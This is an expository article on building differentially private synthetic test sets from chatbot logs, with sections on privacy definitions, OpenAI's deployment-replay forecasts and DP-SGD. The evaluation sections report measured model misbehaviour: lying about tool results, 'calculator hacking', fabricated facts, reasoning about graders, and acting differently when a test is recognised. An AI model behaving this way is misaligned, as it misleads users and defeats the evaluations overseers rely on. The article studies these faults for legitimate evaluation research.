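# Differentially private synthetic data from user logs as test sets for AI models

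## Conversation logs, test sets and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private synthetic text is written by a program that has learned from private documents, under a mathematical limit on how much the text can reveal about any one person. It is useful to AI developers because outside testers rarely see their logs, the stored records of what users and a deployed model wrote and did. These logs are the best evidence of how people use a model and where it goes wrong.

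Suppose a developer is about to release a new chatbot model and wants an independent laboratory to check how often it gives dangerous medical advice. The laboratory could invent questions, but these tend to be tidier than real ones. Real users paste in half a lab report, misspell the drug, or mention only in their fourth message that they are pregnant. The developer has many such conversations on file but is not allowed to share them, because users wrote them in confidence. It can run the test itself, as OpenAI does by replaying real conversations to new models, but then everyone else has to trust the result it reports.

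The proposal is for the developer to release imitations of its private logs. The developer fits a generator to the logs, meaning a model or procedure that produces new text resembling the old. The generator produces prompts, which form the synthetic test set. The laboratory feeds each prompt to the candidate model (the model under test) and collects the replies. A grader, usually another language model with fixed instructions, then marks every reply that shows a given fault. The misbehavior rate is the share of replies marked, so 30 out of 10,000 is 0.3%. The synthetic test set should give a rate close to the one the real logs would give, and should rank two candidate models in the same order as the real logs would.

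A prompt can contain more than one message. If the test is of a model's fourth reply in a conversation, the generator has to supply a conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including the user's fourth message. If the test is of an agent that books flights or edits code, the generator has to supply some or all of a trajectory, which is the full sequence of messages, requests to outside programs and results from one task.

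### Public stand-ins for private logs

Academic researchers cannot experiment on a company's logs either, so much of the published work uses two public collections in their place.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the collection and publication of their chats. The release holds 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 IP addresses, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. About 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but both flagged only 3.73%. A manual check found that most of the turns flagged by only one classifier were toxic, so a misbehavior rate that relies on one grader may be too low. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used 2,522,330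 conversations from a newer, larger version of WildChat and warns of huge, irregular spikes in traffic late in the period.

The other collection comes from a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million of these conversations, held with 25 models from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Users consented through the site's terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal details but deliberately kept the unsafe ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, but the researchers expected the true number to be higher because the tool misses many.

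Nearly half of the LMSYS conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that is no longer worth testing. Zheng and colleagues still considered the prompts valuable because other models can write new answers to them. They ran a small version of the proposed pipeline, using real prompts instead of synthetic ones. They picked 50 conversations in which users had tried to talk a model out of its safety training ("jailbreaks"), gave the prompts to six models, and used the moderation tool to grade the replies. The tool flagged 16% of replies from Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% from Claude 2, 34% from GPT-4 and 74% from Alpaca-13B. With 50 prompts, the gap between 16% and 18% is a single conversation.

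Neither collection is a fair sample of ordinary use. LMSYS users came to probe and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that they put adversarial and explicit prompts early in their sessions. WildChat required no login, which may have drawn people who wanted content that other services refuse. A kind of request that matters for safety but turns up once in a million conversations at a large company may therefore be fairly common in these collections, and common requests are easier for a generator to reproduce. Experiments on these collections probably make the problem look easier than it is.

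### Why removing names is not enough

A simpler plan is to remove the names and release the rest. Zhao and colleagues tried this with WildChat. They ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, together with a name-recognition program and their own rules for ten languages, and they replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes (hashes).

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, then ran a second detector over samples of the cleaned text, and it flagged personal information in over 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the flagged items are names of people and organizations, and many of the people are characters in stories. The rarer categories are more worrying. When the researchers checked the email and street addresses by hand, nearly all were correctly labeled and many belonged to real people. They also found a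 genuine passport number, access tokens for online services, and a work message giving the figure a named person had just agreed to. Presidio, which relies on rules, often misses details that are not neatly formatted. Personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests, presumably because people paste in whole documents. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that standard detectors of personal information do not look for. The researchers told WildChat's maintainers, who took steps to remove the additional material.

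Even if a tool redacted records perfectly, someone could still identify people by linking those records to other data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the classic case. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in "de-identified" medical records by matching them to public voter rolls using only gender, zip code and date of birth. Those three facts uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

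A person's writing style can help identify them in a chat log, as a zip code can in other records. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users, trained classifiers on most of them, and tested whether the classifiers could match the rest to the users who wrote them. The best system was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Most of the identifying information was in word choice, but accuracy was still 42.9% after a model paraphrased every prompt.

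This result has two caveats. The author was always among the system's candidates, and the system did much worse when it also had to determine whether an author was on the list at all (an error rate of about 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing). The study also favored the most active users, and some heavy WildChat users submit near-copies of the same story request for weeks, so part of what looks like style is probably repeated subject matter. That distinction hardly helps the users, because repeated subject matter also links their conversations together.

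After linking a user's conversations to each other, an attacker can try to link them to a named person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent full internet access and pseudonymous text. The agent re-identified, with high precision, users of the forum Hacker News and participants in an interview study run by Anthropic. This work would take a human investigator hours, and obscurity used to protect people mainly because nobody would spend that long identifying them.

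Language models can also redact text, and they catch details that rules miss. But Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object in *Urania* that telling a model to leave out personal details is a protection that depends on how that particular model behaves and may fail with the next version. Synthetic text doesn't guarantee privacy by itself either. Neural networks often memorize their training data, so a generator can repeat a real user's words, and attackers can sometimes tell whether a given record was in that data (membership inference).

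### The definition

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much a whole record can influence the output. It treats everything in the record as identifying, so there is no need to sort identifying details from harmless ones.

Let $M$ be a procedure that takes in logs, uses some randomness, and puts out a result, which might be a fitted generator or a finished set of prompts. Call two logs $D$ and $D'$ neighboring if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Then $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighboring logs and every set $S$ of possible results,

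$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality has to hold in both directions, so a record can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by much. Procedures usually achieve this by adding random noise during the computation. Smaller values of epsilon and delta mean stronger privacy.

Suppose one conversation in the log comes from a dentist in Rotterdam with a gambling debt, and let $S$ be all the synthetic test sets that mention such a dentist. Suppose also that without that conversation, the generator would produce a test set in $S$ with probability one in a million. If delta is zero, including the conversation can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million at epsilon = 1, because $e^1 \approx 2.7$. At epsilon = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the probability can reach 2.2%.

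The same factors limit what an attacker can learn. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the dentist's conversation is in the log can end up at most 73% sure at epsilon = 1, and at most 99.995% sure at epsilon = 10. These are worst cases, and a real procedure may leak far less than its epsilon allows. Near and Darais describe a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or below gives strong protection in most settings. They consider the protection less clear between 1 and 20, the range many deployments have used, because experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always protect people, though they may in some situations.

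The dentist example also shows how DP can conflict with safety testing. If the candidate model fails badly on that conversation and on no others like it, testers would want it in the test set, but a strong DP guarantee makes including it nearly impossible. NIST scientist Gary Howarth has said more generally that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise.

Delta is an allowance for failure. A procedure that publishes each conversation word for word with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.00001. On a log of a million conversations, it would publish about ten. Delta therefore has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Noise-based methods do not normally fail in this all-or-nothing way. For them, delta is more of a choice about how to state the guarantee, and choosing a smaller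 delta gives a larger epsilon. Near and Darais give an example in which the same guarantee can be stated as epsilon = 1.45 with delta = $10^{-2}$ or as epsilon = 4.39 with delta = $10^{-20}$. In *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue for similar reasons that a single pair of numbers gives an incomplete and potentially misleading picture, and they recommend reporting a different measure, Gaussian DP. Most work on synthetic text still reports the pair, so a reader comparing two epsilons should at least check that the deltas match.

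The definition does not cover every harm. If the logs show that people who ask about a certain drug usually have a certain illness, anyone who knows that a person asked about the drug can infer that they probably have the illness, whether or not that person's chats were in the data. DP also allows outputs that happen to resemble a real record. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a DP generator may still write something close in meaning to a rare user's text, and adds a separate requirement to prevent it. DP gives that user deniability, since the same text could have appeared without their data, but this may not reassure users who recognize their own story in a public test set.

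### Adding up costs, and reusing the output for free

Two consequences of the definition do most of the practical work. The first is composition: privacy costs add up. Ten analyses of the same data at epsilon = 0.1 each cost at most epsilon = 1 in total. A developer that draws a new synthetic test set from the same logs every month, at epsilon = 2 each time, has by simple addition reached 24 after a year. (Sharper accounting gives a lower total when there are many steps, and training a neural network involves thousands.)

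The second is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a DP output can weaken its guarantee, provided they do not go back to the private data. This makes a synthetic test set attractive. Once the developer has fitted a generator under DP, it can produce any number of prompts. Testers can translate them, run them against fifty candidate models, and publish every reply without any further privacy loss.

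Liu and colleagues' Urania, a system for summarizing chatbot use, illustrates both properties. It groups conversations by topic under one epsilon, estimates the size of each group under a second, and picks keywords for each group under a third. The total epsilon is the sum of the three. A language model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so this step adds nothing to the total.

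A developer can easily break the condition about going back to the data by accident. They might generate five synthetic sets and release the one that best matches the real logs, or delete every synthetic prompt that looks too much like a real one. Both steps use the logs again, so both need a share of the privacy budget. The guarantee also covers only the release it was made for. If the developer publishes exact statistics from the same logs alongside the synthetic set, those statistics pose the same risk as they would if published alone.

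### Whose data counts as one record

The definition refers to adding or removing "one record" but doesn't specify what a record is. Whatever counts as one record is called the privacy unit. It may be a single message, a whole conversation, or everything one user wrote. Near and Darais consider the choice of unit in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon.

If each conversation has a guarantee of epsilon = 1, nobody can tell much about whether any particular one was in the log. But the guarantee for a user's conversations taken together weakens as their number grows, a property called group privacy. Suppose a user has 200 conversations, most of them about the same divorce. An attacker who wants to know whether this person is going through a divorce can draw on all 200, and the limit for them together is epsilon = 200, which is practically no limit.

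To protect users, the developer can cap their contributions, for instance by keeping five random conversations per user and discarding the rest before the generator uses any data. Each user can then influence the result through at most five conversations, and the procedure adds noise scaled to that limit. A higher cap keeps more data but requires more noise. Caps that reset give weaker protection, since a daily cap can hide what a user did on a particular day but not their daily habits.

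Capping also changes what the test set measures. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that 34% of WildChat's English conversations ask for fiction, and that 2% of the users who ask for it account for more than 80% of those conversations. When they kept one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. If a candidate model misbehaves in 2% of fiction replies and 0.1% of all others, its misbehavior rate is about 0.75% on the full log and about 0.24% on the capped log. Capping alone causes this threefold difference, before any generator or noise is involved. Both rates are correct, but the first describes the average conversation and the second comes closer to describing the average user. A developer that compares the rate on a synthetic set made from capped logs with the rate on uncapped logs will wrongly attribute the effect of capping to the generator.

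The unit of privacy is harder to define for text than for data such as sales records. Public collections identify users only by hashed IP address, which several people may share and one person may change, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its user-level results on WildChat with caution. Text is also often about someone other than the user. If five colleagues each ask a chatbot how to deal with the same difficult manager, a user-level guarantee covers each colleague, but the manager appears in five users' data and gets weaker protection, which nobody has calculated. Near and Darais conclude that a meaningful unit can be difficult or even impossible to define for unstructured data. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) finalized the guidelines in March 2025, with changes that NIST said made the draft's language more precise.

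### Who holds the raw logs

Everything so far assumes central DP, in which one trusted party holds the raw logs, runs the procedure and releases only the output. This is the natural arrangement for a chatbot company because the conversations are already on its servers. It protects users from the testers and the public, but not from the company itself or anyone who breaks into those servers.

With local DP, users don't have to trust the collector, because each user's device adds noise before sending anything and the collector never sees a true record. This makes the results less accurate, since every device has to add enough noise to hide its own user and all of that noise accumulates. Near and Darais give the example of Apple's system for estimating the popularity of emojis, whose results are useful only for the most popular ones. A method with this limitation is unlikely to detect a rare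 way of misusing a chatbot.

Distributed designs aim for the accuracy of central DP but use cryptography instead of a trusted holder. In Bao and colleagues' proposed system, users' devices turn their texts into numerical summaries of meaning and send encrypted reports to two servers whose operators must not collude. The servers compute noisy averages for groups of similar texts without seeing anyone's words, and a language model writes synthetic text from those averages. On four benchmarks, the results were about as useful as those of the best centralized method. This design would suit assistants that run on a phone and leave no log with the developer, but it assumes that each user holds exactly one text. The divorcing user with 200 conversations would first have to choose one.

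## What tests on real conversations measure

The best way to check a synthetic test set is to replay the real conversations to the same candidate model and compare the results. But a replay only estimates how the model will behave after release. OpenAI has published enough about its own replays to show how accurate these estimates are.

Many safety tests don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in April 2026, gives two figures for harassment. On difficult prompts, which OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies were unsafe. On a sample of ordinary recent conversations, the estimate was 0.056%. The higher figure helps developers find weaknesses, but only the lower one indicates how often users will encounter them. A synthetic test set fitted to logs is meant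 to reproduce the lower figure.

### Replaying conversations to a candidate model

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well the method worked for releases in the GPT-5 series.

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation and have the candidate model write the next reply. Graders count known kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the rates. The method tests one reply at a time, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further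 turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. It therefore has no conversations in which someone uploaded a scan of a lab report or used a temporary chat to ask about something embarrassing. A synthetic set made from these conversations would have the same gaps.

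The grader, a version of GPT-5, looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. These included disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. The grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hate on the difficult prompts to requests to translate hateful text, although its policies allow such translations. These errors would affect real and synthetic sets equally only if both contained the same share of translation requests.

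### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The first test measured whether the method could predict if a fault would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so they couldn't show a change. The simulation's lead was much narrower when smaller changes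 were included, with 20 of 27 correct against 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for forecasts of actual rates. Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

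Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change.

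The evidence that the simulation gives better rates than the difficult prompts is also weaker than it first appeared. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis, both favoring their method. Correcting them raised the p-value for this comparison from 0.006 to 0.047, and they say the result should not count as confirmed.

The individual categories show how uneven the forecasts were. All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

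| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation showed that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have predicted from the old rates. It failed badly on "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while presenting the step as a search. It predicted a sharp fall, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

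### Errors from the prompts and errors from the test environment

A replay can go wrong for two reasons. The new model may attract different requests, so the old prompts no longer represent what users ask for. Or the test environment may differ from the real product, for example because a web search returns different pages.

To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. In that run the prompts were the right ones, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the environment. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's misbehavior rate on prompts taken from conversations with GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate on prompts from its own conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

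$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{prompts}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the environment error came mainly from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. A realistic environment is harder to build for agents, because the test also has to supply believable results for their tool calls.

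Privacy protections can also cause errors. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI estimated a higher rate of fabricated facts but suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations was producing false alarms. If so, even this fairly light privacy treatment distorted one of the measured rates.

A synthetic set adds a third ratio, the candidate model's rate on synthetic prompts divided by its rate on the real prompts they are based on. Running both sets through the same environment and grader measures this ratio. Comparing the synthetic result directly with the rate in real use would attribute errors in the environment to the generator, or hide the generator's errors if the two canceled out.

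The 2.5-fold figure is a useful benchmark for this third ratio. A generator that distorts a rate by more than that has a larger effect than the change in users' requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had in any category. When two models are compared, a generator can reverse their order only if it distorts their rates unequally, for example by halving just one of them. Since 9 of the 20 rates changed by less than 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, even a modest uneven distortion could give the wrong answer about which model is safer.

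Old prompts also become outdated. In the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations might have reduced their errors. A synthetic set would need refreshing to stay current, but each refresh from the logs uses more of the privacy budget.

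### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does with users. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, which included coding and mathematics benchmarks, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

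Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

The researchers also looked for "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how someone is grading or overseeing it. GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. The rate was 62% in a group of tests for scheming and 76% in a group for cheating on tasks.

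These results favor replays, but they don't carry over to synthetic prompts. The simulated conversations looked real because they used real text up to the last reply. A generator has to invent the half-finished sentences, irrelevant details and abrupt changes of subject. If it tidies them up, a candidate model may be able to distinguish the synthetic prompts from real ones, even if they cover the same topics in the same proportions as the logs. A developer can check this by running the same detector on synthetic and real prompts. If it flags 40% of the synthetic prompts and 5% of the real ones, the developer has reason to distrust any misbehavior rate measured on the synthetic set.

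The check should be repeated for newer models, because they are better at spotting tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still lists Deployment Simulation among the company's methods. According to Infobae's news report on that publication, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI warns that stronger models more easily notice synthetic data and inconsistent tool results, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The warning also applies to replays of real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

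A test that models recognize can make them look less safe than they are in practice. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behavior on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

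The models often seem to have misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The match between test and real situations was approximate, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result means that testers can't treat the success rate on a recognizable synthetic set as a lower bound on the real rate.

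### Public conversations as a free alternative

Outside laboratories can already replay real conversations without access to private logs, because WildChat is public. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly showed which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

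A synthetic test set made from recent ChatGPT logs can't be expected to have an error below 1.75, the error of the logs themselves. If its error is above WildChat's 2.44, outsiders would do better with WildChat, which uses no privacy budget. For ordinary chat, a synthetic set could therefore improve on WildChat only a little. However, both errors are averages over OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may be less accurate for other companies' models.

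The case for using private logs is stronger for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the WildChat comparison to five models and 19 categories, so their numbers differ from those in the main paper. They judged six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is expected, since WildChat is old and contains little tool use. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

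Across all categories, 95% of the WildChat estimates in this larger comparison were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each fault, once using WildChat and once using real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. A correlation of this size is useful for a first look but too weak to settle a close comparison between two models.

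Outside testers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which may show that a claim is made up. OpenAI's graders can read it, and better prompts won't remove that disadvantage for outsiders. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error for the deception categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the larger comparison, Sheahan and Carroll found the largest increase in error for concealed uncertainty, where it grew roughly threefold. A fair test of a synthetic set should therefore give the grader the same information for the real and the synthetic prompts.

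Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies to be misaligned in any way. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

Everyday chats from WildChat and invented high-stakes scenarios put models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that ordinary faults, such as making things up or giving in to users too easily, may be driving both rankings, so the agreement doesn't establish that WildChat detects serious dangers. Whatever the cause, overall rankings are a weak test of a synthetic set, because it too could put models in nearly the same order without being faithful to the logs.

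### Rare failures and rare prompts

A serious failure might occur once in 100,000 replies or even less often. If a fault has probability $p$ on each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent replies is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

For small $p$, this probability reaches 95% when $n$ is about $3/p$. With 100,000 prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 0.003% of replies, the limit Sheahan and Carroll give for their WildChat tests. For the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in ten million replies, the tester would need about 30 million prompts. A million prompts would give only about a 10% chance. OpenAI says its own experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

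Measuring a fault's rate also requires seeing it more than once. Suppose one model has a fault in 3 of every 100,000 replies and another has it in 6. In a test with 100,000 prompts, the expected counts are three and six, but chance can easily make the better model show more faults. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real conversations, they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a fault only if it appeared at least ten times. Even with about 700,000 replies, this put their detection limit at roughly 0.003%, the rate at which 100,000 replies are enough to see a fault once.

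A fitted generator can produce 30 million synthetic prompts without further privacy loss. Whether the extra prompts help depends on why the failure is rare.

Let $D(x)$ be the share of prompts that are of type $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that the candidate model fails on a prompt of that type. The misbehavior rate is

$$r = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) .$$

A model's overall misbehavior rate doesn't show whether it fails rarely on ordinary prompts or consistently on rare ones. Suppose one model invents a search result in one of every 100,000 replies, whatever the subject. Another always gives dangerous advice when a pregnant dialysis patient asks about one particular drug, and one prompt in 100,000 is such a question. A replay of the full logs would measure the same misbehavior rate, 0.001%, for both models.

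If the generator of a synthetic set turns the dialysis questions into general questions about medicines in pregnancy, the first model's failure rate stays at 0.001%, and generating more prompts makes it easier to measure. The second model's failure rate drops to zero, and even 30 million synthetic prompts would not reveal the failure, because none would contain the question that causes it.

Calculator hacking seems to be mostly a rare failure on ordinary prompts. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat prompts triggered it in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, even though people wrote those prompts at least a year before the model existed. A synthetic set that reproduces everyday requests might also trigger it about as often. Replies that reinforce a user's delusions are probably different, because they require a user who has delusions. A synthetic set could match the real logs on most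 of the 20 categories and still leave out the prompts that lead to these replies.

Developers can find out which kind of failure they have by generating many replies to each real prompt on which the model failed. If the failure keeps recurring on the same few prompts, it is rare because those prompts are rare, and the developer should check whether the synthetic set contains anything like them. If it almost never recurs, it was probably a chance failure that could have happened on many other prompts.

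Another way to study rare failures, which Williams and colleagues suggest, is to test risky prompts more often than they occur in real use and then correct the estimated failure rate. If a tenth of the test set consists of questions that make up a thousandth of real use, each failure on them counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. This makes better use of a limited number of tests. But it requires examples of the risky prompts and a good estimate of how common they are, and a generator that leaves out the dialysis questions can't provide either.

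## Training a generator on logs with added noise

The most common way to build a generator is to take a language model trained on public text and continue training it on the private logs, which is called fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gives no privacy guarantee because the model can memorize its training data. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect.

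### How DP-SGD works

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a given text. The gradient contains one number for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of texts and uses the average to adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

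Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide written mostly by Google researchers, set out the private version. Suppose the log has $N$ records and $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$. The training program then repeats these operations:

1. Draw a random batch $B_t$ by including each record with probability $q = B/N$, so that the batch holds $B$ records on average.
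2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than $C$, shrink it to length $C$ without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by $B$.
5. Move the parameters against the result.

As a formula, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

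The clipping threshold $C$ limits each record's influence on an update by capping the length of its gradient. With $C = 0.5$, a gradient of length 10 is scaled down to length 0.5, while one of length 0.2 is unchanged. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ determines how much noise is added relative to $C$. Each parameter's summed gradient receives random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the update.

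A text that the model predicts badly tends to have a long gradient, so clipping shrinks the gradients of unusual texts the most, including perhaps the ones a safety tester wants. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CONTINUOUSBENCH* that this may be why their DP-trained generators kept the style of a collection but lost nearly all of its new facts.

The privacy loss depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling probability, the number of steps and the chosen delta. The learning rate doesn't affect it, and neither does the clipping threshold, because the noise is proportional to the threshold.

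The privacy calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step and wants to know whether one record was in the logs. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its result with the record and the probability without it. This loss varies because the noise is random. An accounting program works out the distribution of the loss for one step, combines it over all steps, and finds the smallest epsilon that satisfies the definition of differential privacy at the chosen delta. Choosing batches at random reduces the total considerably, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the record.

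### A worked example

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) did the study closest to the use of chatbot logs, *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the open model LLaMA (13 billion parameters) on requests that people had typed to chatbots. They used DP-Adam, which clips gradients and adds noise as DP-SGD does, but adapts the step size for each parameter.

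| Setting | Value |
|---|---:|
| Records, $N$ | 180,000 |
| Batch size, $B$ | 4,096 |
| Chance that a record is in a given batch, $q$ | 2.3% |
| Passes through the data | 10 |
| Steps, $T$ | about 440 |
| Clipping threshold, $C$ | 0.5 |
| Noise multiplier, $\sigma$ | 0.81 |
| Noise per parameter, $\sigma C$ | 0.405 |
| Delta | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Epsilon | 5.94 |

In any one step, a record can contribute at most 0.5 to the summed gradient, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.405. Noise of that size doesn't fully hide a single record's contribution, so much of the protection comes from choosing the batches at random. Each record is used in about ten of the 440 steps. If an attacker knew which ten, the same noise would give an epsilon of about 26 instead of 5.94.

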